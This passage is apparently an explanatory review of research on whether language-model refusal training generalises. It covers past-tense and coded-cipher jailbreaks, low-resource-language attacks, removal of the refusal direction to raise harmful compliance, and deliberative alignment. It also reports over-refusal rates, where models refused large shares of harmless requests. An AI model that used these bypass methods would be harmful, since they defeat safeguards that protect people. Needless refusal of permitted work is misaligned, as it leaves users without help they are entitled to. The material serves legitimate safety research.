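These figures depend on the automatic judge. The ones above used GPT-4, but GPT-4o's rate was 65% with a judge based on Llama-3 70B. Rewording the requests in the future tense had less effect. Under the GPT-4 judge, the rates were 61% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The difference between tenses has at least two possible explanations. Safety data may contain more requests about the future or hypothetical events, in which case the past tense is a form of input that training didn't cover. Or the models may treat questions about history as more innocent, which they often are. In that case, the model has misjudged the harm, and the problem lies partly in where the developer set the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, provide some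 evidence for the second explanation. Summaries of their reasoning sometimes described a request as potentially harmful, then cited its historical framing as grounds to answer.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion easily closed the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50. To limit over-refusal, which they measured on 100 borderline but harmless requests, they mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data.

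| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough, and the training also worked on requests it had not included. But the first mixture that eliminated harmful answers also made the model refuse more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off.

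### After the repair

They tested the repaired models only on direct and past-tense requests, so they could not tell whether the training also helped with the future tense, a cipher or anything else. Their comparison of two OpenAI models gives some reason to doubt that it did. With Llama-3 as the judge, an older attack that adds machine-optimised strings of characters succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% to GPT-4o. Whatever OpenAI had done about the older attack had not protected GPT-4o from one that nobody had yet published.

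In 2023, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues framed as role-play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against that kind of attack. It even refused a harmless control request with the same framing. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack worked.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested whether training a model to resist one kind of attack also protects it against others. The study used a model that sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and three kinds of attack that reword or reframe a request. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, the model initially scored between 0.20 and 0.25 against each attack. Training against one attack raised the score for that attack to at least 0.96, even on harmful requests absent from the training. Scores for the two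 attacks left out ranged from 0.18, slightly worse than before, to 0.55, and depended heavily on which attack was used in training.

Training against all three attacks gave scores between 0.87 and 0.99. That is a good result for a developer who wants to cover known attacks, but it is not evidence about a fourth kind, because the test used only kinds that were in the training.

### How pretraining affects the spread of refusal

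Whether refusal spreads to a related task may depend on how the model first learned that task. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied this in two-layer networks, which are small enough to inspect closely. The networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string, and had to work out which one to copy from four solved examples.

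Some networks trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout pretraining. The others started with nine examples of one task for every example of the other and moved gradually to an even mixture. The researchers then fine-tuned each network to output a refusal symbol on one task, while a tenth of the fine-tuning examples trained it to keep doing the other.

After balanced pretraining, refusal spilled over to the task the network was supposed to keep doing, particularly early in fine-tuning, but there was little spillover after imbalanced pretraining. The researchers traced the difference to the routes the tasks took through the network. When they disabled the second layer's attention block in the imbalanced networks, accuracy at copying the first symbol fell to 2%, while accuracy at copying the last stayed at 99%. In the balanced networks, the same change cut accuracy to 52% and 43%,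 respectively. Refusal training built on whatever route a task already used, so it affected both tasks when they shared a route.

Of the 100 balanced networks, the comparison includes only the 22 that learned both tasks well. But the link between shared routes and spillover also appeared across many other training settings, including the rare cases in which a balanced network developed separate routes.

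Bruijns and colleagues treat the spillover as a fault because it is a form of over-refusal, but a developer would want it for an untested skill. Ideally, a harmful request in base64 would share a route with the same request in English, and a harmless request would take a different one. If the toy result carries over to language models, an encoding that a model learns late or from unusual data might get its own route, which refusal training in English would miss. The toy networks also saw examples of the task they were meant to keep doing, which taught them where refusal should stop. A language model sees no such examples for a skill missing from its fine-tuning data, so refusal might spread further into that skill.

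In a second experiment, small networks learned to write short profiles of invented people under rules such as "everyone called Bob has the same job". The pretraining data contained violations at a steady rate for some networks and at a rising rate for others. After fine-tuning on rule-abiding profiles, both groups almost never broke a rule when writing freely. But when the researchers gave them openings that triggered a particular rule, the networks pretrained with a steady violation rate broke it more often, a difference that sampling ordinary output had not revealed.

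Sharing a route helps only if the model can also tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, examined how pretraining affects this ability in language models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rewrote harmful web text to explain why it was harmful, and added examples of refusal. Some models received this material from the start of pretraining, some received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and some never received it and saw only safe text.

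The earlier a model received the material, the more cleanly a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activity. Before any fine-tuning, the models that had seen only safe text were the least safe, which suggests that a model needs some knowledge of harm to avoid it. But the models with the clearest internal distinction, which had the material from the start, gave more harmful answers under ordinary sampling than models that received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

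### Does competence outrun good conduct?

Mismatched generalisation is an example of a broader claim that training makes AI systems competent in new situations more reliably than it makes them behave well there. Soares (2022) made an early version of this claim in *A central AI alignment problem*. The argument is that almost any training task rewards competence, so a model can get better at reasoning by predicting encyclopedia articles or fixing programs, even if the developer set up the task badly. But only data designed for the purpose rewards declining a harmful request.

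Errors of competence also tend to have visible effects. When a program crashes or two calculations disagree, a capable model can notice and try again. But if a model gives a harmful answer to a user who wanted one, nothing in the conversation indicates an error, so nothing prompts a correction.

Safe behaviour may also be more complicated to learn. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) analysed a standard control problem in which a system has to pursue a goal despite disturbances. They used the Lipschitz constant to compare how sharply the best strategy changes when the goal changes. If the constant is 5, changing the goal by one unit changes the best strategy by at most 5 units. A higher constant generally makes it harder to predict the right strategy for a new goal from those for familiar goals.

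Researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the constant for strategies that guard against the worst disturbances can be arbitrarily many times higher than for strategies that ignore them. Their bound does not guarantee a difference for some systems, although there was always one in their numerical estimates. In a simulation, a controller for a small drone learned practised destinations equally well from safe teachers and an unsafe one, with average errors below 1. On new destinations, its error was 25 with the unsafe teacher and between 145 and 194 with the safe ones. A language-model agent showed a smaller gap in the same direction.

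This last premise is weaker for refusal than for flying a drone. A drone's safe route past an obstacle depends on its destination, but the right response to a harmful request is much the same whatever the request, and refusing is usually simpler than answering.

The best argument that refusal does follow a skill is that recognising harm is itself a skill. To give useful instructions for making a poison, a model has to understand that the request is about a poison, whatever language or code it comes in. If refusal depends on that understanding, it should extend wherever the understanding does. That would explain why a few thousand examples can teach a model to refuse when pretraining needs billions, and it fits the finding that refusal often carries over between languages. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the wider debate, sets out the case that alignment generalises further than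 capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much an AI system acts on its own and how much people supervise it.

### Testing the reply with invented codes

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They invented simple codes that replace letters by a fixed rule, then fine-tuned Llama-3 8B to use one of them, with only harmless examples. Before this training, the model scored zero in the code on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and gave no harmful answers in it. Afterwards, it scored within about three percentage points of its plain English results. It complied with 1.7% of harmful requests in plain English and 40.3% in the code. Since *u* cannot exceed 1, the exposure formula implies that the model refused at most 60% of the harmful requests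 it understood in the code.

The gap remained in a larger model, Llama-3 70B, where harmful compliance rose from 2% in plain English to 63% in a code, while the three test scores changed by at most three points. Other behavior also got worse. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the code from examples in its prompt, sided with the user's stated opinion over the correct answer 69% of the time in the code and 52% in plain English. It gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 16% of the time in the code, up from 2% in plain English.

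The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from Llama-3 8B's internal activity as it read plain English, and applied it to requests in the code. In the middle layers, the classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 99% of the time in plain English and 80% of the time in the code. Guessing would get 50%. In the early layers, it did no better than guessing on the code. When the researchers replaced part of the model's activity on a coded request with its activity on the same request in English, harmful compliance fell from 52% to 2%.

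The reply is partly right. The model detected that many coded requests were harmful, and it still refused when the harm signal was strong enough. But being able to answer questions in the code did not make the signal strong enough for it to refuse.

This result doesn't prove that skill generalizes further than refusal. Every request in the harmless training data got an answer, so the model may have learned to comply whenever it saw the code, as well as learning to read it. Its refusals in plain English barely changed, so the training didn't weaken refusal in general, but it may still have weakened refusal of requests written in the code. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no retraining, showed a much smaller rise when its prompt contained only harmless examples, from 1% to 11%. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet went from 0% to 28% under the same conditions.

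Low rates in commercial products are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant answered only 1% of the coded harmful requests, but 70% of its responses were refusals in ordinary English, as if it had declined to use the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 returned nothing when Li and colleagues sent them coded prompts, which the researchers attribute to filtering by the provider. A filter may protect users well, but researchers then can't tell whether the model's own refusal has generalised to the code.

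A better experiment would use input forms that models learn during pretraining, and safety data that researchers can search to confirm that it doesn't contain them. It would compare models that differ in how fluently they read these forms. If the reply is right, refusal in a new form should approach its English level as fluency improves, and the internal signal of harm should strengthen too. If conduct lags behind competence, refusal should stay below its English level even in forms that the model reads perfectly.

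Fluency would need to be measured carefully, because a poor score on a mathematics test in some code is weak evidence that a model can't understand a harmful request written in it. When Li and colleagues scrambled coded requests by inserting extra characters, a version of Llama-3 8B whose training had included some harmful examples scored close to zero on all three tests, yet still gave harmful answers to 36% of the harmful requests.

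## How far refusal training in one language reaches others

Comparing natural languages comes close to the experiment described above, and researchers have measured transfer between languages more thoroughly than between any other input forms.

### Training in English against toxic text

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reported one of the most encouraging results in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained six models only on English data, using 24,576 prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred text of each pair and needs no separate reward model.

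They then gave the models prompts designed to draw out toxic text in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged across the languages. Larger models improved less, perhaps because the researchers adjusted less than 2% of their parameters. For Llama-3 8B, the figure fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

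However, avoiding toxic text is easier than refusing a harmful request. These were base models, which only had to continue a passage in less toxic language and were not given requests to accept or refuse. Earlier studies cited by Li, Yong and Bach had found that refusal of malicious instructions transferred poorly from English, even to Chinese.

More recent findings on refusal are mixed. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal training in English did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer worked better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), researchers trained models only on languages with plenty of text online. Afterwards, Gemma-2-9B answered 1.16% of the harmful requests in one multilingual test. Qwen3-8B answered 5.88% in the same test and 23.39%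 in another, so a good result for one model on one test is weak evidence about other models or tests.

### Why the effect spreads between languages

Li, Yong and Bach traced the transfer in mGPT to individual neurons. Each neuron in the layers they studied has an activation

*a* = σ(*w* · *x*)

where *x* is a list of numbers representing the model's internal state at some point in the text, *w* is the pattern the neuron responds to, and σ is a fixed function that keeps the result close to zero unless *x* matches *w* well. An active neuron adds a pattern of its own to the model's state, which makes certain words more likely to come next.

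The researchers found 36 neurons, out of mGPT's 196,608, that promoted toxic words and were active after toxic English prompts. Many of these neurons promoted words with similar meanings in several languages. When the researchers turned all 36 down, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. The English training had a similar effect, making the same neurons less active in every language.

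The formula also suggests that training in English should help most in languages whose sentences give the model nearly the same *x* as their English translations. If a Spanish sentence does this, the neuron responds similarly to both versions, and training that quiets it in English quiets it in Spanish too. Sentence retrieval measures this similarity by taking the model's internal state for a sentence in one language, finding the English sentence with the closest state, and checking whether it is the right translation.

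Using 200 translated prompts per language, the researchers found a correlation of 0.73 between retrieval accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity, so retrieval accuracy accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages had high retrieval accuracy and large falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls and also the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

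A developer could use retrieval as an easy warning, since it doesn't require harmful answers or anyone to judge them. But it needs translated sentences, so it can't help with a language the developer hasn't thought of. The correlation was also measured on toxic text in languages with a fair amount of data, because the automatic toxicity scorer supports no others. It is unclear whether retrieval predicts refusal equally well in languages with less data.

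### A direction for refusal

For refusal itself, the most detailed evidence comes from a quantity called the refusal direction. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed it from a model's activations, the numbers that make up its internal state, at a chosen layer and position in the prompt:

refusal direction = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

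The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language to find a direction in the model's activations. It points from a typical harmless request towards a typical harmful one that the model would refuse. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

The researchers computed the refusal direction in one language and tested its effect in 13 others. Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refused. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma-2-9B's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Much of what produces a refusal therefore seems to be shared by many languages.

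The models' ordinary behaviour still varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues argue that the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests are more alike outside English, so a harmful request often fails to trigger refusal even though the refusal direction is the same. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. Llama's score was 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese.

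Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Its score was 0.32, higher than German's, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. The researchers attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that cluster tightly but aren't far from the harmless ones. If so, the score is a poor guide to safety in the languages where a guide is most needed.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) offers another possible reason for the gaps. It found that different languages' safety features barely overlapped in a model's early layers and overlapped much more in the middle layers, but the safety signal was strongest in the late layers. Features of harmless requests also overlapped more than features of harmful ones. A single refusal direction is probably a simplification too, since *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found more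 than one.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only language in that study with clearly limited resources for language technology. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The figures below are shares of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

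| Language | Normally | With the English direction added | English requests, with this language's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 99.8% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 93.2% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 5.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 33.2% |

The Belarusian direction worked on English almost as well as the English one, but the Bashkir direction had almost no effect. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree, and that a direction from a language in which the model hardly ever refuses does not reliably control refusal in any language.

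That conclusion may be too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. The method computes the direction only from harmful requests that the model leans towards refusing. There may be few of these in Bashkir and Tajik, which would make the estimate noisy. In Bashkir, the refusal signal most resembled the English one in layers later than the one Ivanova used.

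The third column of the table matters more for safety training. Adding the English direction roughly halved compliance in Bashkir and Tajik, so some of the refusal mechanism works even in languages where the model rarely refuses. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) also used English activations to restore refusals in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba, but the method failed when the model's original refusal rate was very low or very high.

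The figures should be read with caution because Ivanova tested only one model, on machine translations checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The study also counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, even a confused one. The 92% compliance rate for Tajik therefore indicates that *r* in the exposure formula is low, but doesn't show that *u* is high.

Another result suggests that a small amount of data from one rare language can help with others. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, researchers trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests from a model's activations, using data from widely used languages and a few examples from one rare language. They scored the classifiers by F1, which penalises both missed harms and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. For Gemma, the average was 0.912 on the rare language in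 the training data and 0.908 on other rare languages, which had supplied no examples. For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628. These scores measure only how well the classifiers recognise harm, which is one part of refusing.

### Training in 44 languages and testing in 60

The largest direct test of transfer to languages missing from the safety data is MSafeTemp, a dataset from *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026). The researchers needed harmful requests in dozens of languages, and they built the dataset from templates because human experts are expensive and well-aligned language models often refuse to translate such requests.

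They solved this by removing the harmful part before translating. A language model finds the few words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. In a request for a message urging students to bully a classmate, for example, the slots stand for the students, the bullying and the classmate. A second model checks the template, the first translates the text around the slots, and the second checks the translation. The first model also writes two paraphrases, giving three templates for each request in each language.

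The model then fills each template with harmful terms up to five times, directly in the target language, so one English request can yield 15 versions. It also fills the templates with harmless terms to make requests that are worded like the harmful ones but that a model should answer. A separate step inserts local groups, institutions or events from a reference list for that language.

The researchers turned 2,500 English requests into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, including English. They used 2,000 of the requests for training and kept the other 500, with all their translations, for testing. They also built a separate test in 60 languages from 200 requests in HarmBench, an existing safety test. Sixteen of those languages do not appear in the training data, so this test covers new languages as well as new requests.

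In a small human check covering 11 languages, speakers agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones. They often thought softened or fictional requests were still harmful. Measured over-refusal may therefore include some refusals that people would consider reasonable.

The researchers fine-tuned three small instruction-following models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and a large amount of general instruction data. They then applied DPO to the models' own answers. The table shows average harmful compliance rates on translated requests before and after both stages.

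| Model | 43 trained languages other than English | 16 held-out languages | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 1.2 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 0.1 points |

After training, the rate of harmful compliance in the held-out languages was within 1.2 percentage points of the rate in the trained languages. Refusal training transferred much better between languages than between the different kinds of attack described in the previous section.

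Close relatives in the training data can't explain all of this transfer. The training data included Croatian and Serbian, which are closely related to the held-out Bosnian, and Portuguese and Spanish, which are closely related to Galician. But Basque has no known living relatives, and the training data included no relative of Georgian. On Apertus, harmful compliance still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and from 13.7% to 1.3% in Georgian.

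The averages hide some failures. On Apertus, the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. The other 14 held-out languages averaged 1.4%, almost as low as the trained languages, so Zulu and Hausa account for most of the gap between held-out and trained languages. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the trained languages. The model may previously have understood too little Amharic to give harmful answers, and training may have improved *u* more than *r*, but the experiment can't confirm that.

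All three models had already received safety training from their developers, and some of it may have been in the 16 languages. In that case, the languages were missing from MSafeTemp but not from the models' safety training as a whole. The experiment also used only one set of 44 languages, so it doesn't show whether ten would have been enough. *Who Bridges Safety?* suggests that including some less widely used languages makes transfer more stable.

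### Low harm rates and their cost

Neuwinger and colleagues also tested larger models without retraining them. These are the results on the HarmBench requests. Over-refusal is the share of matched harmless requests that a model refused.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original English | Harmful compliance, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
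| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |

On the original English requests alone, Olmo would have ranked level with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. When the requests were translated, Olmo's harmful compliance rose from zero to 13.7% overall, with rates of 2.4% in French and 25.8% in Albanian. Qwen3.5 did not exceed 1.2% in any language.

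GPT-OSS achieved its low rate partly by refusing almost a third of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 did much better, at least on this test. Over-refusal rose to 17.0% for Qwen3.5 and 45.1% for GPT-OSS on the 500 requests held out of the training set, which mostly use elaborate framing instead of asking directly.

Llama's lower harm rate in translation may also come partly from refusing more requests of every kind. It refused 0.7% of harmless requests in English and 27.8% in Dutch, where it answered only 0.4% of harmful ones.

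Outsiders can't use the near-zero rates for Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS to measure how far refusal transferred, because the developers released the weights but not the training data, and the models may have received safety training in many of these languages. The automatic judge also belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS, so it could favour that model. When the researchers rechecked a sample of other models' answers with two independent judges, agreement on which were harmful was only moderate, although the main effects of training remained.

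Over-refusal can also spread between languages. After the MSafeTemp training, Olmo-3-7B's over-refusal in English barely changed, from 10.3% to 10.1%, but its average across the other languages rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. In Bosnian, which was held out of the training, it rose from 0.8% to 28.3%, so the model had learned to refuse in Bosnian without learning equally well when not to. A large increase isn't inevitable, since Llama-3.1-8B's average rose only from 4.5% to 5.3% and Apertus-8B's fell from 10.3% to 6.3%.

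After fine-tuning alone, over-refusal averaged 28.4% for Olmo and 14.1% for Llama. The second training stage, DPO, greatly reduced both while keeping harmful compliance low. But all three models lost some ability in mathematics, and Llama's score on a test of school-level problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%. The researchers suggest that the quality of the general instruction data may explain part of that loss.

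### Harms that depend on local knowledge

A test translated from English mostly measures whether a model applies a familiar rule in another language, because the requests keep their meaning. But a model needs local knowledge to recognize that some requests are harmful. To refuse to write propaganda for a local extremist group, for example, it has to know what the group is. Even perfect transfer of refusal training from English won't help if no English example taught it that.

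In one German example from MSafeTemp, Olmo-3-7B refused all five versions of a request to organise a harassment campaign when the people involved were generic, such as football fans and a referee. It complied when the request named a far-right movement and used a far-right term for naturalised citizens. Those refusals show that the model could recognise harassment in German. It may not have learned what the local terms meant, or it may have learned their meaning but failed to connect them with harm. After training on MSafeTemp, it also refused the far-right version.

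Local details don't always make a request more likely to succeed. On HarmBench, they lowered harmful compliance for five of the seven models. But when the researchers changed only the local details, fewer than half of the requests that got a harmful answer in either the generic or the local version got one in both. Some of the largest increases in harmful compliance were in languages with little text online. In Hausa, for example, a newer Apertus model answered 11.1% of the translated requests and 38.6% of the localised ones. The two sets contain different mixtures of requests, so the local terms may not explain the whole increase.

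*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) separates two ways in which safety varies by country. Malicious requests differ because they involve local platforms and economic conditions, and ordinary requests can contain details that are sensitive only in one country. A translated English test would miss many cases of both kinds. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asia, found that models still had trouble with culturally specific risks and often failed to distinguish sensitive material from material that was clearly safe or clearly harmful.

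Teaching models more about each culture would help but probably isn't enough. *AdaCultureSafe* (2026) paired 24,000 cultural knowledge questions with 24,000 tests of respectful behavior, and found that models did not reliably use their cultural knowledge to behave respectfully. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests separately whether a model knows a taboo, whether it applies that knowledge in a realistic conversation, and whether it becomes oversensitive to the subject.

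For safety training, these cases fall between a new input form and a new kind of harm. The developer may already have a policy against harassment or extremist propaganda, but someone has to work out what it covers in each country. MSafeTemp automates much of that work by having a language model write the cultural reference lists. The lists can draw only on what that model learned in training, and the researchers manually reviewed only the lists for a few languages they knew.

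### Languages the models already knew

The main limit of the MSafeTemp result is that the 16 held-out languages were probably all in the models' pretraining data. Before the new safety training, the three models gave harmful answers to between 11% and 16% of requests in those languages on average, which they could hardly have done without understanding a good deal of the languages.

The experiment therefore tests refusal in languages that a model already reads but that one safety dataset omits. A developer whose model picked up a language from web text without anyone checking is in the same situation, so the result is directly relevant to latent capabilities. The internal evidence suggests that refusal transfers because the model already represents sentences in these languages similarly to their English translations when refusal training begins.

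A model that learns a language after safety training would have to connect it to a refusal mechanism that already exists. The results for Zulu and Hausa suggest that this might fail, even though the models had probably seen both languages. If a model understands a language poorly during safety training, refusal may transfer to that language only partly, and the risk could then grow as the model's understanding improves.

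## Training on written rules and general character

Most refusal training gives a model examples and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. The rule it infers may work only in the languages it understood during training. Developers have therefore tried teaching models the written rule directly, and rewarding general traits such as honesty, hoping these carry over to situations nobody planned for.

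### Teaching a model its safety policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method for directly teaching written rules to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In earlier methods, developers used written rules only to label answers as good or bad, and the model learned from the labels. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the new method as Constitutional AI plus a chain of thought.

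OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. In the supervised stage described earlier, the model learns from examples of reasoning about a written policy. OpenAI removes the policy itself from these examples so that the model has to recall the rules. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers more prompts, and a judge model with access to the policy scores its answers.

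During reinforcement learning, the judge sees the prompt and the final answer but not the reasoning. BlueDot's introductory article *deliberative alignment* says that penalising a model's reasoning could teach it to hide unwanted thoughts while still acting on them. It also says that a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A model might then cite the policy out of habit while something else determined whether it refused, so its citations would not reliably predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar language.

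Teaching a policy this way doesn't have to take much data. *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, presents an open dataset of about 1,000 examples of reasoning from a safety policy. Training on it lowered models' general reasoning scores by only 1.1% on average.

### Applying a rule to an encoded request

One of OpenAI's examples uses ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. A user asks in ROT13 for a way to take payments that the police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the message letter by letter in its chain of thought, compares the request with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses.

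Once o1 has written the request in English, its safety training covers the rest of the task. This suggests that a model could refuse requests in a form missing from its safety data, as long as it can translate them into a familiar one.

Suppose that, for requests it understands, a model writes out the meaning in English with probability *q*. It then refuses with probability *r*₁, and otherwise with probability *r*₀. Its overall refusal rate is

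*r* = *q* *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₀

Suppose a model refuses 98% of the requests it translates into English (*r*₁ = 0.98) and 60% of those it doesn't (*r*₀ = 0.6). It then refuses 94% of all these requests if it translates 90% of them, but only 71% if it translates 30%. A model may have to decode ROT13 step by step, but it can read a familiar language directly and may never restate the request in English. The method could therefore work better for codes like ROT13 than for languages the model reads easily.

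Li, Sovrano and colleagues ran experiments with invented codes that give this account some support. Harmful compliance almost disappeared when they substituted internal activity from the English version of a request. Writing the request out in English may have a similar effect without altering the model's internal activity directly.

But a small experiment suggests that reasoning learned in English doesn't automatically transfer to other languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a project that adapted the STAR-1 method to several languages, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training with translated reasoning made the model safer than training in English alone, often even when the test was in English. However, developers can translate the reasoning only into languages they have thought of. A larger model might also transfer its English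 reasoning better.

A model can understand a request and still misapply the policy. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense tests, o1 models sometimes recognised the potential harm and answered anyway. More reasoning gives a model more chances to notice harm, but also to justify answering.

### Evidence on unfamiliar requests

OpenAI tested o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for resistance to attempts to get around refusals and for over-refusal. The o1 models had the best combination of results. The blogger thezvi noted in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had designed the attacks for models without this kind of training. New attacks could target the chain of thought.

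OpenAI also reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", meaning situations unlike those in the training data. Its announcement gives no figures for this claim and does not list the languages or encodings OpenAI kept out of training. The ROT13 example shows that o1 can apply a policy to a message it has decoded, but o1 may have practised refusing encoded requests during training. Judging generalization to untested input forms requires measuring how well a model refuses encoded and non-English requests when its safety data contained neither.

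A written rule may also help with new kinds of harm. A policy against helping people break the law covers crimes missing from the training examples, provided the model recognises them as crimes. It helps less when the harm is legal, or when nobody has yet decided what the policy should be. More broadly, thezvi argues that the method helps a well-meaning model avoid mistakes within a written framework but does not fix a bad framework or a model with bad aims.

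### Unsafe answers that remain

There is some evidence that models have safety knowledge that ordinary refusal training doesn't get them to use. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* tested refusal-trained models on unfamiliar attacks, sampling several answers to each prompt and selecting the best. Safety improved considerably as the number of answers grew. The researchers concluded that the models had the necessary knowledge, but that refusal training had taught them to rely on superficial shortcuts. They proposed training models to reason from guidelines instead.

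Sampling several answers can make a model look better informed than it is. If a model gave a safe answer 30% of the time at random, a set of eight answers would contain at least one safe answer 94% of the time. Finding a safe answer among the eight still shows that the model can produce one, so further training can reinforce such answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found a similar inconsistency in models that had learned to reason about safety. They trained six smaller models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) on the reasoning and answers of seven reasoning models, and sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt in three tests. On many prompts where a model gave a harmful answer, more than half of its eight answers were safe.

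A larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Weak teachers also greatly reduced their students' general ability. The largest student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The researchers traced the unsafe answers to the student's earlier behaviour. They gave each answer to the student's versions from before and after safety training, and compared the two versions' internal states at the end of the text. The states were more alike for unsafe answers than for safe ones. When the researchers picked the answer with the least similar states out of eight, harmful compliance fell by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the test. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning. Picking answers this way also lowered scores by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test.

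These results come from small models that learned from other models, whereas OpenAI's method trains a reasoning model on its own reasoning. The same automatic judge filtered the training data and scored the results. Still, the findings suggest that training on policy reasoning can leave a model capable of its old behaviour. A model might return to that behaviour more often when the input takes an unfamiliar form, though Pathmanathan and Huang did not test this.

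When a model refuses inconsistently, its measured refusal rate makes it look safer than it is, because users can ask again. If a model gives a harmful answer to some request 20% of the time, a user who asks eight times has an 83% chance of getting at least one.

### Judging what the answer gives away

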